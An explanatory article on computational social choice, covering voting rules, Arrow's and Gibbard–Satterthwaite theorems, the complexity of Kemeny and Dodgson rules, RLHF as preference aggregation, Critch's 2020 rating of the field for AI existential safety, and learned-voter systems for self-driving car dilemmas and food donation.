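# Computational social choice and the aggregation of many people's preferences by AI

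## What social choice studies and what computation adds

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' separate preferences into one decision. Elections are the standard case, but the theory applies wherever several people evaluate the same options and need a single outcome, as when a jury ranks skaters, a committee fills a post, or a company wants one chatbot to suit millions of users. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet started the subject in the 1780s, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Computational social choice is a branch that dates from the late 1980s. Its researchers treat voting procedures as algorithms and study how long they take to run, how easily a voter can exploit them, and how much information they need.

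A preference profile lists everyone's preferences over the same options, expressed as rankings, approvals or ratings. An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes a preference profile and returns a winner, a ranking, a set of winners or a lottery. Voting rules are aggregation rules, and so is a line of software that averages users' scores. People usually have to choose a rule before they know the preferences, so theorists judge a rule by how it behaves on every possible profile. Axioms are properties that theorists may require of a rule, such as never overruling a unanimous preference.

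### Nine voters and six rules

Suppose nine people choose among A, B and C. Four of them rank A>B>C, three rank C>B>A and two rank B>C>A.

Plurality counts only first-place votes. A has four, C has three and B has two, so A wins, even though five of the nine voters rank A last.

Instant runoff starts from the same first-place counts. It removes the option with the fewest, moves each of its ballots to the next option ranked on that ballot, and repeats. Here B drops out, its two ballots go to C, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

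The Borda count gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it, so with three options each ballot gives 2, 1 and 0 points. B wins with 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 points, and A and C get 8 each.

Copeland's rule compares every two options by majority vote and scores each option by its wins minus its losses. B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3, while C beats A by 5 to 4, so B scores 2, C scores 0 and A scores −2. B is also a Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option head to head.

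Kemeny's rule returns a whole ranking, the one with the fewest disagreements with the ballots. A disagreement is counted each time a voter orders a pair of options the other way. Here the rule returns B>C>A, so B again comes first. Three voters disagree with that ranking about B and C, four about A and B, and four about A and C, for a total of 11. The largest bloc's ranking, A>B>C, has 13 disagreements, and each of the other four possible rankings has at least 12.

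Under approval voting, each person marks any number of options as acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. The nine rankings alone do not determine the winner. If everybody approves only their first choice, A wins with four marks. If everybody approves their top two, B wins with nine. If the two B>C>A voters approve both B and C while the rest approve only their favourite, C wins with five.

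Each of the three options therefore has a reasonable claim to be the group's choice. The rules also disagree on less contrived ballots, some more than others. In *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) simulated elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates and ranked the candidates by score, by repeatedly removing the winner, and by repeatedly removing the loser. With plurality scores, removing winners gave a substantially different ranking from the other two methods. With Borda scores, all three rankings were nearly the same, presumably because a Borda score uses the whole ballot and changes little when one candidate is removed.

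### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

A Condorcet winner does not always exist, so electing one, though it looks like an attractive policy, is not always possible. Take three voters with the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. The majority preferences do not form a ranking, even though each voter's preferences do, and whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

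Condorcet and his successors examined voting procedures one at a time. Arrow turned the question round and asked which procedures have a given set of properties. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, the conditions are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, ties included.
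- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking follows in every profile, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the social ranking orders two options depends only on how each person orders those two.

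Arrow's theorem is that with more than two options, and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

Pairwise majority voting fails social ordering, as the cycle shows. Borda fails independence. In the example with nine voters, A and C tied at 8 points. If the four A>B>C voters move B to the bottom and rank A>C>B, C rises to 12 points while A stays at 8, even though no voter has changed their mind about A against C.

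The Condorcet cycle is the underlying reason that every rule must fail somewhere. A group of voters is decisive if the social ranking follows them on every pair of options about which they all agree. The Pareto condition makes the whole electorate decisive. The standard proof has two steps and shrinks that group until one person is left.

The first is that a group that can impose one preference on everyone else can impose any. Suppose a group can impose A over B when everyone else prefers B. Its members rank A>B>C, while everyone else ranks B above both A and C, and ranks A and C in any order. The social ranking puts A over B because of the group and B over C because of unanimity, so it puts A over C. By independence, the social ranking of A and C can depend only on how people rank those two, and people outside the group could rank them either way. The group can therefore impose A over C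 whatever everyone else prefers. Repeating this argument extends the group's power to every pair.

The next step is to split a decisive group in two and assign the ballots of the cycle, with A>B>C for one part, B>C>A for the other, and C>A>B for everyone else. Both parts prefer B to C, so the social ranking places B above C. If it places A level with B or higher, then it also places A above C, which only the first part prefers. If it places B above A, only the second part prefers that. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed against everyone else and is therefore decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group of one voter, who is a dictator.

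Scholars disagree about what the theorem implies for democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry, the political scientist William Riker took it as proof that populist democracy is impossible. Others reply that nobody should insist on all five conditions, and independence is the condition most often criticized. Gerry Mackie illustrates the objection with the American presidential election of 2000. Independence keeps people's opinions of Abraham Lincoln from affecting the public's ranking of Bush and Gore, which seems right, but it also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

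### Misreporting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow took the rankings as given, but voters can report whatever they like. In the nine-voter election under plurality, the two B>C>A voters end up with A, their last choice. If both pretend that C is their favourite, C wins by 5 to 4. If ties go to C, C wins even if only one of them does this.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if it accepts every combination of rankings, always picks exactly one winner without using chance, and has at least three options that can each win under some combination of rankings. In a dictatorship, one fixed voter always gets the option they like best among those that can win.

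*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) gives a shorter version of the theorem that omits the condition that there be at least three possible winners. The theorem needs this condition because a majority vote between two options is strategyproof and has no dictator.

The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. Suppose that one voter changes her ballot without changing the order of X and Y, and the winner changes from X to Y. If she ranks Y above X on both ballots, then a voter whose true preferences match the first ballot would gain by casting the second. If she ranks X above Y on both, a voter whose true preferences match the second would gain by casting the first. A strategyproof rule therefore never allows such a switch, so it satisfies a condition very similar to independence. One can construct a full social ranking from such a rule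 by moving each pair of options in turn to the top of every ballot and noting which of the two wins. That ranking also satisfies Arrow's other conditions, so there must be a dictator.

### Ways out

Both theorems assume that the rule must handle any rankings, but people's preferences often have more structure. If the options lie along a line, such as left to right or cheap to expensive, and each person likes options less the further they are from a personal favourite, the preferences are single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite on top. The nine voters fit this pattern with the options in the order A, B, C. Counting favourites from the left gives four As, two Bs and three Cs, so the median, the fifth of the nine, is a B. The three ballots of the cycle fit no such line, because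 the middle option of three on a line is never anyone's last choice, and every option in the cycle is somebody's last choice. Choosing the median favourite is also strategyproof. A voter to the left of the median who exaggerates leftward changes nothing, and one who claims a favourite to the right of it can only move the result further away. But somebody has to know beforehand that people's preferences have this shape, and preferences rarely do when a question has several independent dimensions.

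Another way to avoid the problem is to use randomness. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is strategyproof, because a voter whose ballot is drawn cannot do better than by voting truthfully. In the example, this method gives A a 4 in 9 chance of winning, C 3 in 9 and B 2 in 9, so B, the Condorcet winner, is the least likely to win. More refined methods include maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats in expected majority comparison. Many people would find any lottery hard to accept for a one-off decision, but a system that makes the same kind of choice thousands of times can more easily spread its answers over several options.

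The last route is to ask people for ratings, which carry more information than rankings. Arrow deliberately excluded strength of preference because he saw no sense in adding up different people's satisfactions. If we accept that ratings mean the same thing from person to person, the rule can add or average them and pick the option with the highest utilitarian welfare, meaning the sum or average of everyone's benefit. This gives a proper ranking with no dictator, and how any two options compare depends only on their own ratings. But nobody has a good way to check that one person's 7 out of 10 equals another's, and a voter who understands the rule will report tens and zeros.

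### Who won, and how long it takes to find out

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick, of the engineering school at Georgia Tech, published two papers in the same volume of a social choice journal. Both papers examined how much computing voting rules involve, a question economists had mostly passed over.

The vocabulary comes from complexity theory. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one takes a long time. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for all of NP. NP-complete problems are both NP-hard and in NP. Most researchers believe that no fast algorithm for them exists, but nobody has proved it.

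Finding a plurality, Borda or Copeland winner takes little more than counting. Finding the winner can be much harder under a rule that Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) devised in 1876. Dodgson's rule picks the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on voters' ballots to become a Condorcet winner. Among the nine voters, B needs no swaps, and A and C need two each. With many options, the search for the fewest swaps can take impractically long. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (1989) that it is NP-hard to tell whether a given candidate has won under this rule.

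They proved the same for Kemeny's rule. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings and twenty have more than two billion billion, and no known method always avoids a huge search in large cases. The problem is hard only when there are many options, but it can be hard with few voters. By 2001 researchers knew that four voters could be enough, and the case of three stayed open for another 25 years. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, proved that three are enough, using a construction that an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, had found. The model first solved the case of five voters in under seven hours of unattended work, then the case of three in roughly four more hours. Peters then spent much longer making the argument simple enough to read. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved the result independently.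 With two voters the problem is easy, because either ballot is an optimal answer.

Even checking a finished Kemeny ranking is hard. Boehmer and colleagues count this as a separate drawback because it makes the result difficult for outsiders to audit.

These results describe the worst case, and ordinary cases are often much easier. For Kemeny's rule, Madarasi notes that if every head-to-head majority exceeds two thirds of the voters, the majorities cannot form a cycle and so directly give the ranking. For Dodgson's rule, Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe pointed out in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed number of candidates, though its running time climbs steeply with that number. Homan and Hemaspaandra (2005) proved in *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners* that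 when voters far outnumber candidates, a simple greedy method very frequently finds the winners and indicates when its answer is certain to be correct.

### Hardness as a shield against manipulation

In the other 1989 paper, Bartholdi and colleagues tried to use intractability as a defence against manipulation. Even if every reasonable rule can be manipulated in principle, some rules might make the manipulator's calculation too long to carry out. They imagined a voter who knows everyone else's ballot and wants a particular candidate to win. Under plurality, Borda and Copeland, the voter can follow a simple procedure. The voter puts the favourite first, then fills each place below with any remaining candidate who can go there without preventing the favourite from winning, and gives up if no candidate fits. They proved that this procedure finds a successful ballot whenever one exists.

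The recipe fails for a variant of Copeland's rule that chess federations have used to break ties. Among tied candidates, the winner is the one whose beaten opponents have the highest total Copeland score. The result is still easy to compute. But when a manipulator moves one candidate above another, the change can alter the tie-break score of everyone who has beaten either of them, so a ballot meant to help the favourite may help a rival more. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that deciding whether a successful ballot exists is NP-complete.

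NP-completeness is a weaker protection against manipulation than it sounds, because it guarantees only that some elections are hard to manipulate, and these may be rare. With five candidates there are only 120 possible ballots, and a laptop can try them all. Coalitions of voters with unequal weights can face hard problems even with few candidates, but those proofs also concern the worst case, and Toby Walsh and others have questioned whether real elections resemble it. Single-peaked preferences, which prevent cycles in majority voting, also tend to make manipulation easy to compute. A designer worried about strategic voters would do better to limit what they can gain from manipulation than to rely on it being hard to compute.

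### Deciding on limited information

Computer scientists also began to measure distortion, which is how badly a rule can choose, in the worst case, because rankings don't show how much people care. Suppose that the four A>B>C voters value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other five give 3, 2 and 1 to their first, second and third choices. A then has a total of 45, against 16 for B and 13 for C, so A is by far the best outcome in utilitarian terms. If the four instead valued A at 3, B at 2 and C at 0, B would lead with 20 to A's 17. The rankings are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings has to treat them alike and will sometimes choose badly.

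Often no full ranking is available. Sorting a hundred options by pairwise comparison can take one person more than 500 judgments, and nobody will rank every answer a chatbot could give to a question. Much of the later work in the field therefore deals with partial ballots. It covers which questions to ask which people, and what a rule can still guarantee when each person has judged only a few options.

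### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026, some of the field's hardness results lost their support, an assumption stronger than the belief that P and NP differ. This assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. ETH held that for some constant $c>0$ every algorithm needs about $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. A stronger form, SETH, concerned longer clauses and implied ETH.

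OpenAI published an algorithm that takes roughly $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. This number is still enormous, but for every fixed $c > 0$ it is below $2^{cn}$ once $n$ is large enough, which refutes both hypotheses. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gave another refutation, and an internal Claude model found the core of it without human input.

Researchers in social choice had used the two hypotheses to show that their algorithms were close to the best possible. For example, *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) proves that one variant of Kemeny's problem with $m$ candidates has no algorithm that runs in about $1.4^m$ steps "unless SETH fails". *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* (2022) relies on both hypotheses for lower bounds on rules that elect committees. SETH has now failed, so bounds of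 this kind have lost their support. But the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. To settle whether a faster voting algorithm exists, someone would have to find one or find another reason why there is none.

The new algorithm for 3-SAT does not change the NP-hardness results for Dodgson, Kemeny and manipulation. These results mean that a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems would give P = NP, and the new algorithm is nowhere near polynomial. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026), Fortnow writes that P versus NP is still open and that he does not expect it to be settled in his lifetime. The new algorithm is also unlikely to make Kemeny rankings faster to compute.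 Its speed-up does not carry over to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables, and Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will beat the solvers already in use.

### How language models learn from people's comparisons

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of writing to predict how a piece of text continues. This makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question is not always a useful answer. So the developers have the model write two or more answers to the same request, and they collect many comparisons from raters, people who pick the better answer. Since people cannot judge every answer the model will ever write, the developers use these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single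 score predicting how much raters would like that answer. They then adjust the language model in many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters disagree about tone, politics and how much caution a medical question calls for, but the reward model still gives each answer one score. Fitting it to their comparisons therefore aggregates their preferences, even if the developers thought they were only predicting them.

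## The 2020 assessment that rated the field highly for AI safety

Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, concluded that computational social choice was one of the most useful fields for people worried about AI to work in. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored each of ten research areas on a ten-point scale to advise students and researchers who were thinking of changing fields. He uses "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to extinction, or worse.

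The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI do what people want. It grew out of a longer report from the same year, *ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which related 29 research directions to existential risk. The report's central concept was "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop. AI could be prepotent without being superintelligent.

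### The scores

Critch scored each area on three things. Helpfulness is how much the likely results of the research would improve existential safety, whoever uses them. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed, so an area can be fashionable and still neglected. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

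| Area | People / AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015, 2020, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness (coping with unfamiliar conditions) | zero / single | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of idealized decision-makers) | zero / single | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | zero / multi | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Preference learning | single / single | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
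| Side-effect minimization | single / single | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | single / single | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable) | single / single | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Fairness in machine learning | multi / single | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Computational social choice | multi / single | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | multi / multi | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |

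Computational social choice is the only area to score at least 7 for both helpfulness and educational value, but its lead is thin. Interpretability and accountability score higher on helpfulness, and interpretability's two scores also total 14. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he wrote the post with essentially no deference to other researchers' judgment, so a one-point difference means little.

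The gap between 7 and 1 is harder to attribute to noise. Preference learning, which includes RLHF, got 1 for helpfulness because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers well enough to sell them products and show them advertisements. He also thought it would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving governments less time to negotiate treaties about them. He took the same view of most work on AI alignment, which he defines narrowly as getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants.

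The second column of the table explains much of this. Critch classified each area by the simplest arrangement of people and AI systems it applies to, with the people named first. Preference learning is "single/single" because it applies even to one person and one AI system. Computational social choice is "multi/single" because it needs at least two people who may disagree, but only one system acting for them, such as a chatbot with millions of users. He believed that the problems in more complex arrangements were generally more important and more neglected. The label gives only the simplest case where a field is useful, and his argument for social choice is mostly about a world with many people and many AI systems.

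### The argument for an algorithmic social contract

Critch thinks technical research helps most when it prepares for what he calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures on developers, such as the demand that AI be fair or that it not cause human extinction. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible when the methods for meeting it are ten years of research away than when they are one year away. Researchers who publish honest partial solutions in advance take that excuse away. In his view, work on fairness and interpretability addressed demands that people were already making, while social choice would address a future demand that AI as a whole be beneficial to human society and under its control.

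His forecast starts when companies can build transformative AI that reliably does what its user wants. He expects them to sell it because sales bring in money and information, keeping it to themselves would look anti-social, and political elites will be happier if the companies share it. Many people and organizations would then have powerful AI of their own.

Even if each of these systems served its owner well, society could become much harder to understand. People would lose track of important developments and so lose the ability to hold the world economy to account for their happiness and survival. Events would move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account, in a kind of "algorithmic government". Critch concedes that humanity could in principle agree to slow down instead, but he doubts that present legal norms could keep such an economy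 stable.

Algorithms that police other algorithms need principles to enforce. Critch calls these the algorithmic social contract, the broadly agreeable principles, "if any", that algorithms are expected to obey in relation to human society. In 2018 he considered writing an article on the idea, but found that Iyad Rahwan had already made the case. Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes the contract as "a pact between various human stakeholders, mediated by machines". Engineers speak of a human in the loop when a person supervises an automated system. Rahwan argued that for algorithms that steer billions of cars or filter the news for whole populations, the judgment of society as a whole has to enter the loop, much as citizens have a say in how a government rules them.

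Critch's argument ends with the claim that social choice is the most mature part of computer science for writing such a contract. He defines the field broadly, to include algorithmic game theory and mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a good outcome. Fairness and interpretability were attracting more researchers, but he thought these younger fields had a lot to learn from social choice. He recommends ten works, none with AI in its title, including the 2016 *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* and papers on decisions that recur while preferences change, on committees that represent minorities, and on asking residents how to spend a public budget.

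Critch also argues that people should study these questions now, even though more capable AI might soon answer them better. He calls leaving them to future systems "a terrible idea" because people who had never worked on them could not tell whether the answers were reasonable. In the election with nine voters, for example, an AI could defend any winner with a respectable rule, and only someone who knew the other rules would see that the AI had chosen among them.

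However, he wrote that the field's methods were far from providing an adequate contract and that most of its researchers had not been thinking about existential safety. He referred readers to a 2020 article in which Seth Baum argues against treating social choice as a complete solution to the ethics of AI.

### Would the capabilities spread?

Most of the argument assumes that companies will sell powerful AI widely. Critch admits he could be wrong about this and welcomes research on the alternative. A commenter called Raemon, reviewing the post a year later, saw this assumption as a basic difference between Critch and people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who tended to expect the first developer of general AI to gain an overwhelming advantage.

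The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in the comments that a lot depends on how much more capability extra money buys. If extreme investment produces one system far ahead of all others, whoever controls it has all the power. A good outcome then requires that the system be democratic by design or that access to it be very well guarded. If extra money buys little, ordinary people's AI systems together can match those of companies and governments, and the main problem is getting the systems to cooperate. In the intermediate case, there are many powerful systems but far fewer than people, and Kosoy expected the free market to make existing inequalities of power extreme unless regulation prevented it.

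Concentration would therefore weaken Critch's route to social choice, but social choice would still be needed, because a single dominant system that is supposed to serve everybody is the purest multi/single case. However, the system's owners would have to want to use a fair aggregation rule. Paul Christiano, the first author of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that helped establish RLHF, raised this problem in reply to Kosoy, asking why a group that already had the power would be inclined to use such techniques.

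Events since 2020 don't fully match either picture. Companies sell access to their chatbots to almost anyone, as Critch expected, but customers who rent a model on a company's servers have no control over how it was trained. Far more people can use these models than can decide whose preferences they follow.

Christiano also doubted the steps after the spread. In his comments he argued that methods for aligning an AI with one person would also work for a firm or a government, and that AI systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He thought AI that represented people's interests could help them follow and influence society if they were losing track of it. He agreed that the law might not keep up, but he thought the remedy was to improve the relevant institutions directly, and he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do that.

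Critch replied that strengthening everyone's individual agency does not automatically make society healthier and may speed up its destruction. He argued that AI systems have to fit into society, meaning that they are transparent and people can see they are beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he said, people will fight over what the systems are doing. This is a reasonable answer to Christiano, but it supports the case for some of the other areas at least as well as the case for social choice. Transparency is the subject of interpretability research, and social choice is relevant mainly where people disagree about what counts as fair.

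Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, questioned whether a lack of research was holding back AI governance. Medical equipment makers have to document every step of development and quality assurance, and the regulator can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could require the same of AI developers without any new technology. However, Holtman's example concerns the oversight of companies, and paper records would not help much in the situation that worried Critch, where events move too quickly for people to monitor.

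### What researchers did next

Critch expected social choice to become more popular over the following ten years as pressure grew on technology companies to make decisions for whole societies. Little happened for the first few years. In December 2023, a workshop on Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety met in Berkeley, and its discussions led to a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). In it, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues observed that computational social choice had held its own workshops since 2006 and that many of its researchers belonged to the AI community, yet few had connected it to the alignment of modern AI. Two of the twelve authors, Rachel Freedman and Stuart Russell, worked at CHAI.

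By then RLHF had become the standard way to train chatbots, and Conitzer and colleagues organized their agenda around the choices it involves. One is whom to ask for input. Ideally everyone the system affects would give it, but developers had mostly recruited raters through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The researchers suggest borrowing from the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their votes. Small children and animals would need someone to represent them.

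Another choice is the form of the input, which should be natural to give, informative about people's values, and usable in training. Comments in an open text box are natural and informative, but the training methods of 2024 could not use them directly. Asking people to sort a chatbot's answers alphabetically would give usable data but no information about their values. The options people choose between also have to be decided. They could be single answers or probability distributions over answers, which would let a chatbot vary the side it gives on a controversial question.

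Then somebody has to decide how to combine the input, a step that ordinary RLHF leaves to the reward model. Conitzer and colleagues propose several ways to make it explicit:

- A jury of several people, instead of a single rater, ranks the answers to a request, a chosen voting rule turns their rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the result.
- A model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. Developers apply it to a representative sample of the population and combine the predicted ratings.
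- The system holds a simulated vote among such predicted people each time somebody asks it a question, and returns the winning answer.

The authors don't assume that all the axioms of elections carry over. Under one axiom, adding a near-copy of an option should not change whether some other option wins. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins under plurality with 48%. This axiom matters more for chatbots than for most elections, because near-copies are rare on a ballot but a language model can easily produce ten versions of the same answer. On the other hand, the usual requirement that every vote count equally may be wrong when some raters know much more than others.

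The group might also split up, with each community having an AI system trained on its own members' feedback. Conitzer and colleagues see the appeal but warn that systems with different goals may come into conflict. They would prefer to avoid that situation, or at least to design the systems so that conflict is less likely. This is close to the scenario of many people and many AI systems that worried Critch, though it is only a small part of their agenda.

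Two years later, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research that it describes as primarily "social choice for AI". Its main sections all concern how to train a model on people's comparisons of its answers. They cover the voting rule implicit in reward models, its failures and the alternatives to it. The survey briefly discusses using AI to help people deliberate and govern themselves, which it treats as a complementary agenda.

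Critch was therefore right that the field would attract more work, but much of that work belongs to preference learning, the area he gave 1 out of 10. His objection to that area applies here too, because a developer who pools raters' judgments more fairly gets a chatbot that more customers will accept, which helps sales whether or not it improves existential safety.

Several commenters on the 2020 post had already doubted that the two areas could be kept apart. William_S guessed that people's ideas of fairness would not fit a simple formula, so social choice would need preference learning as a component. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, made a related point about governance demands. These tend to be stated in ordinary language, such as "AI should not deceive people", and a developer has to turn them into a training signal before a system can comply. Learning from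 people's judgments is one of the main ways to do that. On this view, the research on raters is a necessary part of what Critch wanted, and his scores of 1 and 7 rate two parts of the same task.

The other part of the task has received much less attention. It includes how algorithms should hold other algorithms to account across an economy, and who could make a company adopt a rule it dislikes. Better rules for pooling raters' judgments do not answer these questions, and Conitzer and colleagues leave the legal and political side to future research.

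## Learned voters for car dilemmas and food donations

Researchers began simulating votes by predicting people's choices before today's chatbots existed. They first tried this on decisions that come too often or too fast for a real vote. They asked each person to judge example cases, fitted a small statistical model to the answers, and used the model to predict that person's vote on new cases.

### Whom a car should spare

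In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a system from the answers of 1.3 million people to the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Each dilemma shows two groups, such as the car's passengers and some pedestrians, and the visitor picks which group the car should sacrifice. Co-author Iyad Rahwan wanted society's judgment to be part of such decisions. The system works in four steps.

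1. **Collecting choices.** The website gathered 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The researchers described every outcome by 23 numbers. These cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types (a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor, a dog), and how many there are in all.
2. **Fitting a model to each voter.** A voter's model is a list of 23 weights, $\beta$. It scores an outcome $x$ by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, which gives $\beta \cdot x$. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise to every score. The chance that the voter prefers $x$ to $z$ is then $\Phi(\beta \cdot (x - z))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows. The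 program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.
3. **Compressing the models into one.** A car about to crash has no time to consult a million models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance.
4. **Aggregating at decision time.** The car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest. The researchers meant this only for cases where the car cannot avoid the collision and the law does not settle what to do.

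The researchers proved that the fourth step gives the same result as a vote. The averaged model assigns a probability to every ranking of the outcomes, and they treated each probability as the share of an imaginary electorate that holds that ranking. In that electorate, plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule would all elect the outcome with the highest average score, or place it in a tie for first.

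The proof uses a relation called swap-dominance. Outcome $a$ swap-dominates outcome $b$ if every ranking with $a$ above $b$ has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with $a$ and $b$ swapped. In the averaged model, the outcome with the highest score swap-dominates all the others, because the noise is the same for every outcome.

Now suppose that $a$ swap-dominates $b$, but some rule elects $b$ and not $a$. Some voters rank $a$ above $b$ and have no counterpart with the two exchanged. On each of their ballots, we move $b$ up to just below $a$, then move $a$ down to $b$'s old position. If rising on a ballot never hurts an option and falling never helps one, $b$ still wins and $a$ still loses. But the ballots are now the original ones with $a$ and $b$ exchanged, so a rule that treats all options alike must elect $a$. This contradiction shows that no such rule can elect $b$ without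 $a$. The theorem does not cover instant runoff, under which an option can lose because some voters ranked it higher.

Real electorates rarely have this structure. In the election with nine voters, no option swap-dominates any other, so the rules could disagree. They agree about the car because the third step has already replaced the population with one average person whose answers vary at random, so the choice to average the weights matters more than the choice of voting rule.

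### How accurate the models are

The researchers first tested their method on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. When 20 voters with ten weights each answered 30 comparisons apiece, the fitted models picked the same winner from five outcomes as the true weights in 84.3% of cases. With 100 comparisons per voter, accuracy rose to 92.4%. With 20 weights and 30 comparisons, it fell to 74.6%, so 14 answers are little data for estimating 23 weights.

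Nobody knows the true weights of the website's visitors, so on the real data the team could test only how well the averaged model summarizes the individual models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count over a sample of individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes, and 95.1% when there were ten. Both methods use the same fitted models, so their agreement does not show that the models match the visitors' preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error in individual models to cancel out in the average.

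Rachel Freedman and colleagues applied a simpler method to kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. They asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patient, and turned the answers into one weight per type. The weights break ties between sets of transplants that treat the same number of patients. Noothigattu and colleagues object that the weights don't measure how much society benefits from a transplant. If people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times out of ten, the young patient gets nine times the weight, but the benefit to society isn't necessarily nine times as large.

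### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, applied learned voters to the work of the nonprofit 412 Food Rescue. Shops and canteens offer it surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organization to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day a dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted to spread the food more evenly, but that could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

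The researchers built 23 models, for three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (a couple counted as one) and six donors. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers built no models for the people who eat the food, reasoning that these people had no experience of how the service runs and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them. The staff of food pantries and shelters had to speak for them instead.

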